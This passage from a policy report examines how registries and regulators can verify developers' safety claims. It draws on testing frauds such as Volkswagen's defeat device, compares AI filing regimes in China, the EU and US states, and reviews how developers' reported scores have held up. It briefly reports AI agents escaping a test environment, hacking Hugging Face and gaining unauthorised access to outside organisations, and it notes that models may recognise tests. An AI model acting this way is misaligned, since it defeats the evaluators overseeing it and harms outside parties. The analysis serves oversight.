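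FDA (2026) found that CCIC Huatongwei, a laboratory in Suzhou, had copied results from other studies or otherwise created false or invalid data. Guinea pig weights before and after treatment were the same across supposedly separate studies. In one type of test, every mouse gained weight at every weighing, which is biologically very unlikely. Rabbits implanted with different device components had identical tissue damage scores. The laboratory blamed poor training, an unclear scoring standard and a pathologist who had since resigned, but FDA replied that none of this explained the identical results.

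Many of these clues can't be seen in a single report. A device maker that pays for one test sees only its own report, while FDA receives reports from many clients of the same laboratory and can compare them. An AI registry could do the same if several developers hired the same outside tester.

### Energy Star and the petrol-powered alarm clock

Energy Star is a voluntary US label for appliances and electronics that use less energy than comparable models. In 2010, EPA and the Department of Energy ran the program, which covered more than 40,000 models. For most product types, manufacturers sent in their own efficiency figures and certified them as true.

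To test this system, GAO investigators set up four fake manufacturers, with websites, rented mailboxes and mobile phones, and applied for certification of 20 products that did not exist (*Energy Star Program*, 2010). Energy Star certified 15, rejected two, and had not answered about the other three when the investigation ended.

One of the 15 was a petrol-powered alarm clock the size of a small generator, with the model name "Black Gold". An automated system approved it because the energy figures were plausible, and EPA officials thought that probably nobody had read the description. The fake manufacturer's website showed the certified air cleaner as a space heater with a feather duster stuck to it. Staff did query a dehumidifier that was supposedly 20% more efficient than any certified rival, but they approved it after the fake company confirmed the figure by email.

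Energy Star required independent verification for only four of the 20 products, and both of the products it rejected were among those four. It rejected a fan after staff contacted the testing body named in the application, which was real, and learned that it had never tested the fan. It rejected a light bulb that lacked certification from a designated laboratory. The air cleaner also required verification, but when investigators left the safety file number blank, staff asked them about it and accepted their answer without checking it. Of the 16 products that needed no outside verification, Energy Star certified 14 and rejected none. The sample is small and GAO chose the products itself, but the results suggest that verification works when the agency contacts the verifier directly.

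Because all 20 filings were false, GAO could count how many the programme caught, which ECHA's yearly figures cannot show. The exercise did not measure how many real manufacturers lied. An AI registry could test its own staff in the same way, by having an outsider submit dossiers with known faults.

Officials defended the programme by pointing to checks that GAO had not tested, including laboratory tests of popular products already on sale. They also relied on manufacturers to test their rivals' appliances and complain, which had worked at least once, in a case involving some LG refrigerators. GAO answered that such checks happen only after a product has reached the market. Officials also hoped that the threat of prosecution for false statements would deter cheats, but the warning on the application forms cited the wrong title of the US Code.

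Wendt reported in *Energy Star Beefs Up Requirements and Enforcement* that the programme began to overhaul its certification after the embarrassment. Since 2011 manufacturers have had to use an EPA-recognised laboratory, and an independent certification body has had to review the results before a product can carry the label. The laboratory may belong to the manufacturer if the certification body supervises it. Certification bodies must also test at least 10% of the models they have certified each year, using units bought in shops where possible, because a manufacturer could send a specially prepared sample.

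These changes would keep the alarm clock from being certified. They do less about the certifier's incentives, because the manufacturer chooses and pays the certifier. Researchers altered that arrangement in an experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. EPA planned to close the programme in 2025, but Congress funded it for 2026.

### Fuel economy and the best of many runs

In the US, carmakers also measure the fuel economy of their own cars, usually with prototypes. Regulations specify the test in detail. The car runs on rollers in a laboratory, following a fixed pattern of speeds. The EPA repeats about 15 to 20% of these tests at its own laboratory in Michigan.

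In 2012, after complaints from drivers, EPA audited a Hyundai Elantra and measured lower mileage than Hyundai had reported. It then checked other models from Hyundai and its sister company Kia. That November the two companies lowered the mileage ratings of most of their recent models, typically by one or two miles per gallon and in one case by six for highway driving. They blamed procedural errors at their test centre in Korea. In a 2014 settlement covering nearly 1.2 million cars, they paid a $100 million penalty and gave up emission credits worth even more.

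The error was mainly in an earlier measurement. A car on rollers meets no wind, so the laboratory needs to know how much drag to simulate. The manufacturer measures this by letting the car coast in neutral on a track and timing how quickly it slows. If the manufacturer understates the drag, the rollers resist the car too little and its test result improves. EPA's own roller test will show the same improvement if EPA uses the same drag figure, so someone has to repeat the coasting test as well to catch the error.

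EPA alleged that Hyundai and Kia had picked favourable coasting results from a large number of runs when they should have used the average. This kind of selection can have a large effect even if nobody invents a number. If a company does ten runs whose results have a standard deviation of 3% and reports the best, its figure will on average be about 4.6% too good. Clinical trial registries exist partly to prevent such selection. A developer that tries ten sets of prompts on a dangerous task and files the lowest score would be doing the same thing, and an outsider who repeated only the filed run would confirm that score.

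The settlement required the companies to set up a separate group to oversee their testing, and to audit their own cars until the new arrangements were working. In 2015 EPA issued detailed guidance to the whole industry on how to measure drag. EPA had also found a problem with how Ford used sound measurements. Ford had labelled its C-Max hybrid with results from the Fusion, another hybrid with the same engine and transmission and a similar weight. The rules allowed this, but the C-Max had a less aerodynamic body, and in 2013 Ford cut its rating from 47 to 43 miles per gallon. Chemical companies call this kind of borrowing read-across, and it failed here because the rules ignored a difference that affected fuel economy.

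EPA still relies on manufacturers' tests for fuel-economy labels. In 2025 Congress reduced the fines for missing the national fuel-economy standards to zero. That removes one motive for exaggerating mileage, but good mileage still helps sell cars.

### Volkswagen and the test that a car could recognise

Repeating the official test works only if the product behaves the same way during the test as it does in normal use. In a 2010 investigation, GAO noted that some appliance makers might be using computer controls to manipulate their energy results. Volkswagen used software to manipulate emissions results in about 11 million diesel cars worldwide.

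Volkswagen's engineers knew the details of the official test. They wrote software that detected when a car was on the test rollers by monitoring its steering, speed, air pressure and how long the engine had been running. The software ran the emission controls fully during the test but weakened them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides, a group of pollutants that damage the lungs. The filed results were real measurements, and a regulator who repeated the test would have got much the same numbers.

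The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, expected to show that American diesels were cleaner than European ones. It commissioned West Virginia University to measure the emissions of three diesel cars on the road with portable instruments. In 2014 the university reported that a Volkswagen Jetta had emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times, although both had passed laboratory tests in California. The third car, a BMW, mostly complied on the road.

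Even then it took more than a year to establish the cause. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and in December 2014 began a recall to update the software. California's regulator tested the updated cars and found that their emissions were still too high. Volkswagen admitted what it had done in September 2015, after EPA and California refused to approve its 2016 models. The refusal made delay costly for Volkswagen and gave the regulators more leverage than ECHA had over Esso, whose substance stayed on the market throughout the dispute.

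EPA then told carmakers that it might test any car under normal driving conditions, without publishing the details in advance. This testing led it to accuse Fiat Chrysler in January 2017 of using undisclosed software in about 104,000 diesel vehicles.

Europe's system was weak partly because a manufacturer could choose which country's authority to ask for approval of a new model, and paid the technical service that carried out or witnessed the tests. From September 2017, the EU also required new models to pass an emissions test on the road. Since September 2020, another law has required each country to check vehicles already on the market, with at least one test for every 40,000 new registrations and a minimum of five tests a year. The European Commission can run its own tests and fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 per vehicle.

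Newer diesels emit far less nitrogen oxide on the road than those sold at the time of the Volkswagen scandal. Official carbon dioxide figures, however, still come from the laboratory. In 2024 the Commission published readings from fuel meters inside cars first registered in 2021. Petrol and diesel cars emitted about 20% more carbon dioxide than their official figures, and plug-in hybrids about three and a half times as much. The gap for hybrids can arise without cheating. The official calculation assumed that owners would charge them far more often than they do, an error that could be found only with data from ordinary use.

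### Which check catches which failure

| Failure | Checks that missed it | Check that catches it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented results (IBT, CCIC Huatongwei) | Reading the report; asking for records by post | Inspecting the original records on site; comparing reports across clients |
| Signatures for audits without records (Jiangsu Kerbio) | Accepting the signed statement | Asking to see the record of each audit |
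| False figures for a product that may not exist (Energy Star) | Automated screening; emailing the applicant | Contacting the named tester; buying the product and testing it |
| Favourable runs (Hyundai and Kia) | Repeating the last step with the company's own inputs | Repeating every step; obtaining the results of all runs |
| Results borrowed from a different product (Ford) | Applying a rule about which products count as alike | Testing the product itself |
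| A product that recognises the test (Volkswagen) | Repeating the official test | Testing in ordinary use, or in ways the company cannot predict |
| Wrong assumptions about use (plug-in hybrids) | Any laboratory test that shares the assumption | Collecting data from users |

AI differs from these products in ways that affect most of the rows. A car model stays on sale for years with few changes, and an inspector can buy one, whereas a developer can change an AI model overnight for every user. If a re-test a month later gives a different result, the developer can say, perhaps correctly, that the model has changed. To check that explanation, the registry needs a fixed copy of what the developer tested.

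AI registries also have few models to check. EPA can repeat 15 to 20% of fuel-economy tests and learn something about the industry, but a registry that receives 20 filings a year and checks a fifth of them will examine only four. Patterns such as CCIC Huatongwei's repeated weights are easier to spot among hundreds of reports than among a handful. But a registry with 20 filings can check all of them. It also doesn't need to buy several units in case one is faulty, since copies of a model are identical.

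The hardest difference to overcome is that regulators have no standard test for dangerous abilities. EPA could tell Hyundai that its mileage was wrong because regulations specify the speeds, the temperature and the fuel. Nobody has agreed on an equivalent procedure for testing whether a model can help an amateur make a virus. Scores also depend on how testers elicit a model's abilities, so a discrepancy between a developer's score and a retest is weak evidence that the developer did anything wrong. A published standard would make results comparable, but developers would then know exactly what to prepare for, as Volkswagen did. A language model may also learn to recognise a test without anybody intending it, whereas Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to do this.

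## What AI registries require and what authorities can check

China has come closest to a standard test for AI models, though the test mostly covers what a chatbot may say, with very little on what it could help someone do. China's regulator also tries out public AI services before approving them. The European Union relies mainly on documents, but it can test a model if they aren't enough. American states mostly ask developers to publish their own safety rules and follow them.

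### China's filing before launch

A company that offers generative AI to the Chinese public must file with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, if the service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice this covers typical chatbots and image generators. An app that only calls a model someone else has already filed is registered separately with the CAC's local office.

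By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed the filing and another 955 apps had registered, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's notice of new entries, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). At the end of March 2025, 346 services had filed, according to China Daily's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025). The regulator accepted 133 filings in September and October 2026, more than two a day.

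The official rules say little about the procedure. Bit Wise, in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, pieced it together from policy documents and interviews with Chinese lawyers between April and June 2024. A company submits:

- a security self-assessment
- its service agreement
- its rules for the people who label training data
- a list of blocked keywords
- the questions it used to test the model

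The company also creates test accounts so that provincial officials can use the model before launch. Some of the lawyers said the CAC had outsourced this testing to other agencies. If officials dislike the answers, the company adjusts the model and tries again, sometimes for several rounds. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the Financial Times that the tests took months, according to The Decoder. Many of the questions concerned politically sensitive topics and President Xi Jinping.

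Scholars have disagreed about whether this amounts to registration or licensing. Angela Huyue Zhang wrote that many companies only had to register their security assessments with local offices. Matt Sheehan wrote that regulators withheld acceptance until they were satisfied with the model, which made the process more like a licence. The interviews support Sheehan's view for public chatbots, but the lawyers contradicted each other on some details, such as whether provincial offices run their own tests. The procedure was also still changing in 2024.

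The public can see which services the regulator has accepted, and an app must display the name and filing number of the model it uses. The regulator does not publish unsuccessful filings. One lawyer told Bit Wise that a company cannot really fail, because it can always adjust its model and try again. Outsiders therefore cannot calculate how often the regulator finds a fault, although they can do so, with some care, for ECHA's chemical dossiers.

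### The Chinese pass marks

The self-assessment follows TC260-003, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document from the national committee on cybersecurity standards (TC260). It lists 31 risks, including incitement to subvert state power, age discrimination and the disclosure of trade secrets. A company may do the assessment itself or hire an outside agency. If it does the work itself, its legal representative must sign the report, along with the managers responsible for the whole assessment and for its legal part.

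The document sets these minimum samples and pass marks:

| What the company tests | Sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | At least 4,000 items | At least 96% free of the listed risks |
| Training data, checked with software | At least 10% of all the data | At least 98% free of the listed risks |
| The model's answers, checked by people | At least 1,000 questions | At least 90% free of the listed risks |
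| The model's answers, checked by keyword | At least 1,000 questions | At least 90% |
| The model's answers, checked by a classification model | At least 1,000 questions | At least 90% |
| Questions the model should refuse | At least 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | At least 300 | Refuses at most 5% |

The company writes the questions. It should have at least 2,000 for testing the content of answers, including at least 50 on each of the 17 risks involving politics or discrimination and at least 20 on each of the other 14. It should also have at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. These numbers are recommendations, and falling short of them does not affect the report's overall conclusion, but the samples and pass marks in the table are requirements.

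The last row of the table keeps a company from passing with a model that refuses every question and so never produces a forbidden sentence. The company must also show that the model answers acceptable questions about sensitive subjects, such as China's political system, history and ethnic groups. Tests for dangerous abilities could include a similar control. If a model fails every question about making a virus, the developer could be asked to show that the model still answers ordinary biology questions, to rule out a broken test.

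The national standard GB/T 45654-2025, *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), took over from the earlier document on 1 November 2025. It keeps nearly all of these numbers but changes their status. The main text contains the 90% pass mark for answers and the earlier document's rule that companies may not use a data source if more than 5% of its content is illegal or "unhealthy". The sizes of the question banks and samples, and the other pass marks, are now in an appendix marked "for reference". The "T" in the standard's number means that the whole standard is formally a recommendation. A company that ignores the appendix still takes a risk, because the standard is meant to support filing and to serve as a reference for regulators.

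The sampling requirement for training data now applies separately to text, images, audio and video. A company that trains a model on all four would have to check 16,000 items by hand, up from 4,000 in the earlier document. A single automated check of the model's answers to 1,000 questions replaces the separate keyword and classifier checks.

A thousand questions is enough to measure an overall pass rate well. A service that gives acceptable answers 88% of the time would reach 90% by luck in only about 3% of attempts. But the standard sets no separate pass mark for each risk, so a service can pass overall while failing completely on one of them. In a bank of 2,000 questions with 50 on each political risk, a service could give forbidden answers to every question on three of those risks and still score 92.5%.

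The choice of questions matters even more. A company can raise its score by writing easier ones, so comparing one developer's 95% with another's 92% is no way to tell which model is safer. The standard also suggests that companies collect questions that trigger risky answers, use them to improve the model, and then test it again. It does not require different questions in the final assessment, so a company might train its model on some of the questions used to test it. The regulator has some protection against this because the company hands over its questions and officials can try their own.

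China's filing requirements barely cover dangerous abilities. The 2024 document advised companies to watch for AI that might deceive people, copy itself, write malware or help make biological or chemical weapons. The 31 listed risks don't include these dangers, and none of the pass marks measures them. The 2025 standard omits the section that contained the advice. Chinese filings therefore show that a regulator can require test results and try the product for more than a thousand services, but not that it could do the same for the abilities that most worry Western lawmakers, for which tests are harder to write and much harder to mark.

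### The EU's database of high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems that companies put to sensitive uses separately from the general-purpose models that many of those systems are built on, and its public database is for the systems.

Article 49 requires a provider, usually the company that developed the system, to register it before putting it on the market if its use is on the Act's high-risk list. Software that ranks job applicants is an example. Public authorities that use such systems must register too. The form, in Annex VIII, asks for:

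- the provider's name and contact details
- the system's name and intended purpose
- a short description of the data it uses and how it works
- the countries where it is available, and whether the provider has withdrawn or recalled it

The provider also attaches the instructions for use, its own declaration that the system complies with the Act, and a certificate if an outside body had to assess the system. The provider does not attach test results.

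Anyone can read most entries, but those on policing, migration and border control go into a closed section, and those on critical infrastructure go into national registers. Article 71 makes the Commission responsible for running the database but does not require it to check what providers enter.

The evidence, including test methods and results, is in the technical documentation, which the provider keeps and must show to authorities on request. National authorities can also demand access to the training and test data and, as a last resort, the source code. These are strong powers, but an authority has to decide to use them. A member of the public who looks up hiring software in the registry can see that its provider says it is lawful, but cannot see the evidence for that claim.

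None of this operates at full scale yet, because the EU has postponed it. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a package of simplifications called the Digital Omnibus. The final version, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), is dated 8 July 2026 and came into force on 27 July. The rules for high-risk uses such as hiring now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026.

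The delay is partly due to missing technical standards. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, the one on quality management. Until the others are published, authorities have little agreed practice for judging whether a company's evidence is adequate.

The Commission had also proposed ending the Article 49 duty to register systems that providers have themselves judged exempt from the high-risk rules. A provider can decide that its system is exempt because it performs only a minor task, even though it is used in a high-risk area. It might argue this about a program that sorts job applications by language. The final text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), leaves Article 49 unchanged, so the duty remains. This matters to auditors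 because companies that wrongly exempted themselves would be very hard to find if they did not have to register.

The omnibus also gave the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, sole responsibility for checking most systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, such as a chatbot that a company builds on its own language model. The AI Office can request information, inspect a company on site or remotely, and recover its costs when it finds a breach. A company may decline what the law calls a simple request, but any answer it gives must be correct. The AI Office can also require an answer by formal decision.

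### Model reports in the EU

The Act's requirements for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the omnibus did not postpone them. Developers of the most powerful models must notify the Commission, evaluate the models and reduce serious risks. They must also keep technical documentation of their evaluations and the results, but they need to hand it over only when the AI Office asks.

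Developers that sign the voluntary code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, promise more. They send the AI Office a Model Report by the time they release a model, or up to 15 working days later if they have good reason. In the report, they must describe the model, explain why they consider the remaining risk acceptable, and state the conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold. They must also include the results of their own evaluations and any available reports from outside evaluators. If no outsider evaluated the model, they must justify that.

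This is much closer to a dossier an expert could review than anything in the public database. The code also requires testers to put about as much effort into elicitation as a realistic wrongdoer would.

For each relevant evaluation, the company must include at least five randomly chosen examples of what the testers entered and how the model responded. These can reveal problems that the score doesn't show, such as a model failing a hacking test because its software tools kept crashing. But if crashes spoiled 10% of the runs, five random examples would miss the problem 59% of the time. The AI Office can ask for more examples, and probably should for an important test.

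Signatories send the full Model Report to the AI Office, not to the public. They publish a summary only if one is needed to deal with the risks. A company that does not sign must still comply with the Act and show its compliance in some other way. Signing does not create a legal presumption of compliance. According to the European Parliament briefing, only formal European standards do, and by October 2026 the Commission had not requested any for general-purpose models.

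### What the Commission can demand, and what it has done

Under Article 91 of the Act, the Commission can demand the developer's documentation for these models and any further information it needs to judge compliance. Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate a model, or appoint independent experts to do so, if that information is insufficient or to investigate a serious risk. It can request access through the model's API or through deeper technical means, including the source code. Under Article 93, the Commission can require a developer to fix a breach or reduce a risk, and it can restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

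The Commission has been able to enforce these powers, with fines if necessary, since 2 August 2026 (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). On 24 August the AI Office used one of them to send developers its first formal requests for information (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, who did not name the companies (Euractiv, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026) put the number of recipients at more than thirty, but it is a Spanish blog post and a relatively weak source.

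Some of the requests followed two incidents that summer. An OpenAI agent, a model that can carry out tasks on its own, escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office asked both companies for more information after deciding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarised a Euronews report. This was a compliance check of a sort, but the AI Office carried it out in response to the incidents rather than by selecting companies at random.

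Legal experts dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. One likely difficulty is that its duties apply to models on the EU market, and a model that misbehaves in a company's own tests may not be on that market. Asked about the OpenAI incidents in September, a Commission spokesman said that the Act was "fully enforced" and that recalls were possible in extreme cases. The Commission would not say which versions of the models were available in the EU (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A registry could provide this information if it recorded each version and where it was available.

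In late November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) still described the Commission as questioning OpenAI and Anthropic. None of these accounts mentions an evaluation under Article 92 or an order under Article 93. The EU can legally re-test a developer's claims, but there is no public sign that it has.

### New York's portal

New York opened a registration portal on 10 November 2026, and from 1 January 2027 no large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model (one above the law's compute threshold) in the state without a current filing. This resembles the "no data, no market" rule in REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, but the New York filing contains mostly names and addresses.

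Section 1428 of the state's General Business Law, set out in the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), requires:

- the developer's name, and every name under which it does business
- the addresses of its head office and its New York offices
- its main owners
- three contacts, the first of whom must answer official inquiries

New York requires a privately held developer to list everyone who owns at least 5% of it, or did in the past five years. If the developer or its parent is publicly traded, the developer lists only those who own at least 50% of it, and often no one does. A developer that goes public may therefore disclose less about its owners than it did before.

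The developer must renew the filing every two years, or sooner if the model gets a new owner or the information changes materially. The state publishes a list of developers that have filed, without their contact details. Officials can check most of the form against company records. Finding an undisclosed 5% owner would take more work, but it would not require knowledge of AI.

The section lists only identity, ownership and contact information, and does not require developers to name a model or make claims about its capabilities or safety. The list follows a requirement that the filing contain "all the information required by the office", the state body that runs the portal. That wording might allow officials to ask for more, but a developer could reasonably argue that the list is exhaustive.

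Developers give New York their safety evidence separately, under other parts of the same law. They publish a frontier framework, which explains how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, and a transparency report for each new model. For models they use internally, they also send summaries of their risk assessments to the state. New York took this approach from California.

### California's published promises

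California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, did not create a registry. It covers developers that use more than 10^26 operations to train a model, and most of its requirements apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million.

A large developer must write, publish and follow a frontier framework. The framework must explain how the company decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident, involving certain kinds of AI misuse or loss of control, that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The framework must also explain what safeguards the company applies, how it uses outside evaluators and how it protects unreleased models from theft. The law lets the company choose its own tests and danger thresholds.

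The developer publishes a transparency report when it releases a new model. The report summarises the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk and their results, and states how far outside evaluators took part. The developer may black out trade secrets and security details, but it must describe what kind of information it has removed and why. It must also keep the full version, which would be valuable to an investigator, for five years.

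The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its own internal use of its models, every three months or on another agreed schedule. The public cannot obtain these summaries through a records request. The summaries cover some of the internal use missed by registries that include models only from public release, but officials cannot use them to repeat a test.

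The approach comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which proposed policy based on "trust but verify". *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) described SB 53 as a blueprint for measures that generate evidence. Companies' reports on how they manage risk and what goes wrong would let the state compare their methods before it writes further rules.

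Ziosi and colleagues, in their Carnegie report on putting such laws into practice, argue that the need has become more pressing. In the year after SB 53 passed, models found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. According to the report, much of the law's value depends on choices California has yet to make, such as how detailed a framework must be and how officials should sort incident reports. An auditor can check compliance with a framework that names a test, a level of effort and a score at which the company will stop, but not with one that promises only "appropriate testing", because that promise would be impossible to break.

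Several people involved in the Carnegie report have since joined organizations with a direct interest in its subject. One of its writers now works at the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the filings, and one of its advisers now works at OpenAI.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argued in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law "provides no systematic way to verify compliance". The group expected enforcement to depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's attorney general. It was arguing against using SB 53 as a national standard, so it had reason to emphasize the law's weaknesses.

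The criticism is largely right about routine checks, because no official has the job of testing models or reviewing a sample of companies' records. SB 53 does forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, allows the attorney general to sue over them, and protects employees who report dangers. But a developer could keep a promise to run a virology test before each release by running it with weak prompts, then truthfully publish a low score for a model that might still be dangerous.

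Ziosi and colleagues do not really deny this. They call the law a first step and say California will need to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem", meaning the people and organisations able to test models and review companies' evidence. They disagree with the critics more about timing than substance, because they think it is worth collecting companies' accounts before the state has a good way to check them. That seems reasonable as long as nobody treats the published reports as verified in the meantime.

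Illinois has since passed a similar law, SB 315, which also requires developers to have an independent audit.

### Voluntary federal testing

The US federal government keeps no registry of AI models, and in 2026 it still reviewed new models only with their developers' consent. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Department of Commerce, has had testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024, when it was called the AI Safety Institute. Government testers can use a model before its release and tell the developer what they find.

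This arrangement lets federal officials, unlike those in New York and California, run their own tests and check whether a developer has underestimated what its model can do. But a developer can decline to take part, the testers cannot stop a release, and the arrangement produces no public entry that other people can consult. Consent matters less when anyone can download the model, which is how the center tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in 2025.

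### How far each regime can check

What authorities routinely do can differ a lot from what they have the power to do. The table shows the two separately, using the distinction between complete, accurate and adequate evidence. In the EU database and under the American state laws, even a complete set of documents may contain nothing that an official has compared with the model itself.

| Regime | Is the evidence complete? | Is it accurate? | Is it adequate? |
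|---|---|---|---|
| China, generative AI filing | Regulator reviews the attachments before launch | Officials or their contractors try the service themselves | Regulator can withhold acceptance, but its criteria are unpublished and focus on content |
| EU, high-risk database (rules for listed uses from December 2027) | Form has set fields; Article 71 requires no check of entries | Authorities can inspect records, data and, as a last resort, code | Authorities can review the full documentation; most technical standards are missing |
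| EU, general-purpose models | AI Office can demand missing documents and has done so | AI Office can test the model; no public sign yet that it has | AI Office has judged some documents insufficient; the Commission can order changes or a recall |
| New York, portal | Officials can check the form | Officials can check identity and ownership | Filing contains no safety evidence |
| California, SB 53 | Anyone can read the published documents, apart from redactions | No routine testing; attorney general can sue over false statements | Developer chooses its own tests and thresholds |
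| Illinois, SB 315 | Similar to California | Adds an independent audit | Depends on how far the auditor looks beyond the developer's own rules |
| US federal testing | No required filing | Testers can run the model if the developer agrees or has released it for download | Testers can give advice but cannot block a release |

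## How well developers' claims have held up when outsiders examined them

Evidence on developers' claims comes mostly from academics and nonprofit groups, who grade companies' documents or repeat their tests. Some also comes from a British government institute and a lawsuit by the state of California. AI registries have not yet published anything like ECHA's yearly figures on gaps in chemical dossiers. In the available evidence, missing information and weakly supported conclusions are far more common than invented numbers, but few outsiders have had the access they would need to detect invented numbers.

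### What developers leave out

The Foundation Model Transparency Index grades AI companies on how much they publish about their most important model. For *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) contacted 23 companies and scored 13 of them on 100 indicators. An indicator might be whether a company discloses the five largest sources of a certain kind of training data, or the energy used in training. Seven companies wrote their own reports. For the other six, including Anthropic and xAI, the team gathered the information itself, with some help from AI agents.

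The average score was about 41 out of 100. IBM got 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each got 14. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta, which would belong in any registry of the most powerful models, were in a middle group of seven companies that averaged 36.

Companies disclosed least about training data, training compute, and the use and effects of their models. The missing compute figures matter because the thresholds in New York and the EU depend on training compute. AI21 Labs, one of the three top scorers, published its training compute in 2024 (6 × 10^23 operations) but omitted it in 2025.

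Companies usually published many test results, but often too little about their methods for anyone else to repeat the tests. None of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions. A model that has already seen the questions can score well without having the ability being tested, so readers cannot tell how far to trust a high score.

Companies' average transparency score was 58 in 2024 and fell in 2025. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) added indicators, made several others stricter, and scored four companies for the first time, which explains part of the fall. Without those four companies, the 2025 average would have been about 49. But Meta lost 29 points and Mistral 37, while Amazon lost 2 and Anthropic 5, so harder indicators are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

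The index measures what companies publish voluntarily. A low score doesn't prove that a company's dossier would be incomplete, since a regulator can demand in confidence what the company won't publish. Companies that had signed the EU's code of practice scored slightly higher, mostly because they disclosed more about matters such as their usage policies.

Frontier frameworks, which California and New York require, are also thin. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%. The table compares the median company with a hypothetical one that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion.

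| Part of the framework | Median company | Best of the twelve on every criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

Developers can fairly object that a young industry will look bad beside nuclear power, and Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural at this stage. The last column partly answers this objection, because it reflects only commitments that at least one AI company has already made. But its scores are probably somewhat too high, because scoring involves judgement, and taking the highest of twelve scores on each criterion also selects the most generous judgements.

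The wording of the frameworks is a bigger problem for an auditor than the scores. Most of the companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" when describing major steps like pausing development. Their danger thresholds often depend on words like "severe" with no measurable condition, and all twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Several measure their risk relative to competitors, so a rival's reckless release could loosen a company's own standard even if the framework's text stayed the same. Some companies weakened commitments in later versions without explaining why.

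Stelling and colleagues checked whether companies had put a commitment in writing, which is roughly what a completeness check does. They did not check whether companies kept their commitments, so a company with a low score may still keep every commitment it makes.

### Scores that outsiders repeated

An independent tester's score can differ greatly from the developer's even if neither makes a mistake. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved over 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics questions. Epoch AI, the research group that created the test, tried the released version of o3 in April 2025 and got about 10%. OpenAI had tested a different version of the model and allowed it more computing time, and the set of questions had since changed. The two figures could therefore both be right, but the 10% was closer to what customers got when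 they bought access to o3 in April.

A registry that had recorded only "o3, FrontierMath, 25%" could not have determined whether Epoch's result contradicted the filing, because it would have lacked the exact model version, the question set and the amount of computing time.

Developers can also choose which results to show. Chatbot Arena is a website that ranks models by users' votes on which of two unnamed models gave the better answer. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that the site had let a handful of companies test several versions of a model in private and publish only the score they preferred. The paper identified 27 private versions that Meta tested in the months leading up to the release of Llama 4.

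EPA accused Hyundai and Kia of using the same trick with their coasting runs. If 27 equally good versions each received a score with a standard error of 10 points, the highest score would on average be about 20 points too high. Real versions also differ in quality, so some of the top version's advantage would be genuine, but nobody can tell how much from the published score alone.

The site's operators replied that they had invited every company to submit more models, and that the ranking was not unfair just because some companies chose to test more than others. Some of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, whose own models compete on the site. Neither point affects the paper's calculations. Meta submitted a version of Llama 4 Maverick that it had labelled experimental, and this version reached second place. When the operators later ranked the version that people could download, it came 32nd.

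Even professional evaluators often rely on scores they have not reproduced. METR, a research group that assesses the dangers of advanced AI models, studied Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release to judge how much the model could contribute to AI research. The assessment relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an employee (METR, 2026). METR had access to the model for ten business days and ran a few tests itself. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary, although METR approved the final text. METR was unlikely to detect an error in one of the 212 scores this way.

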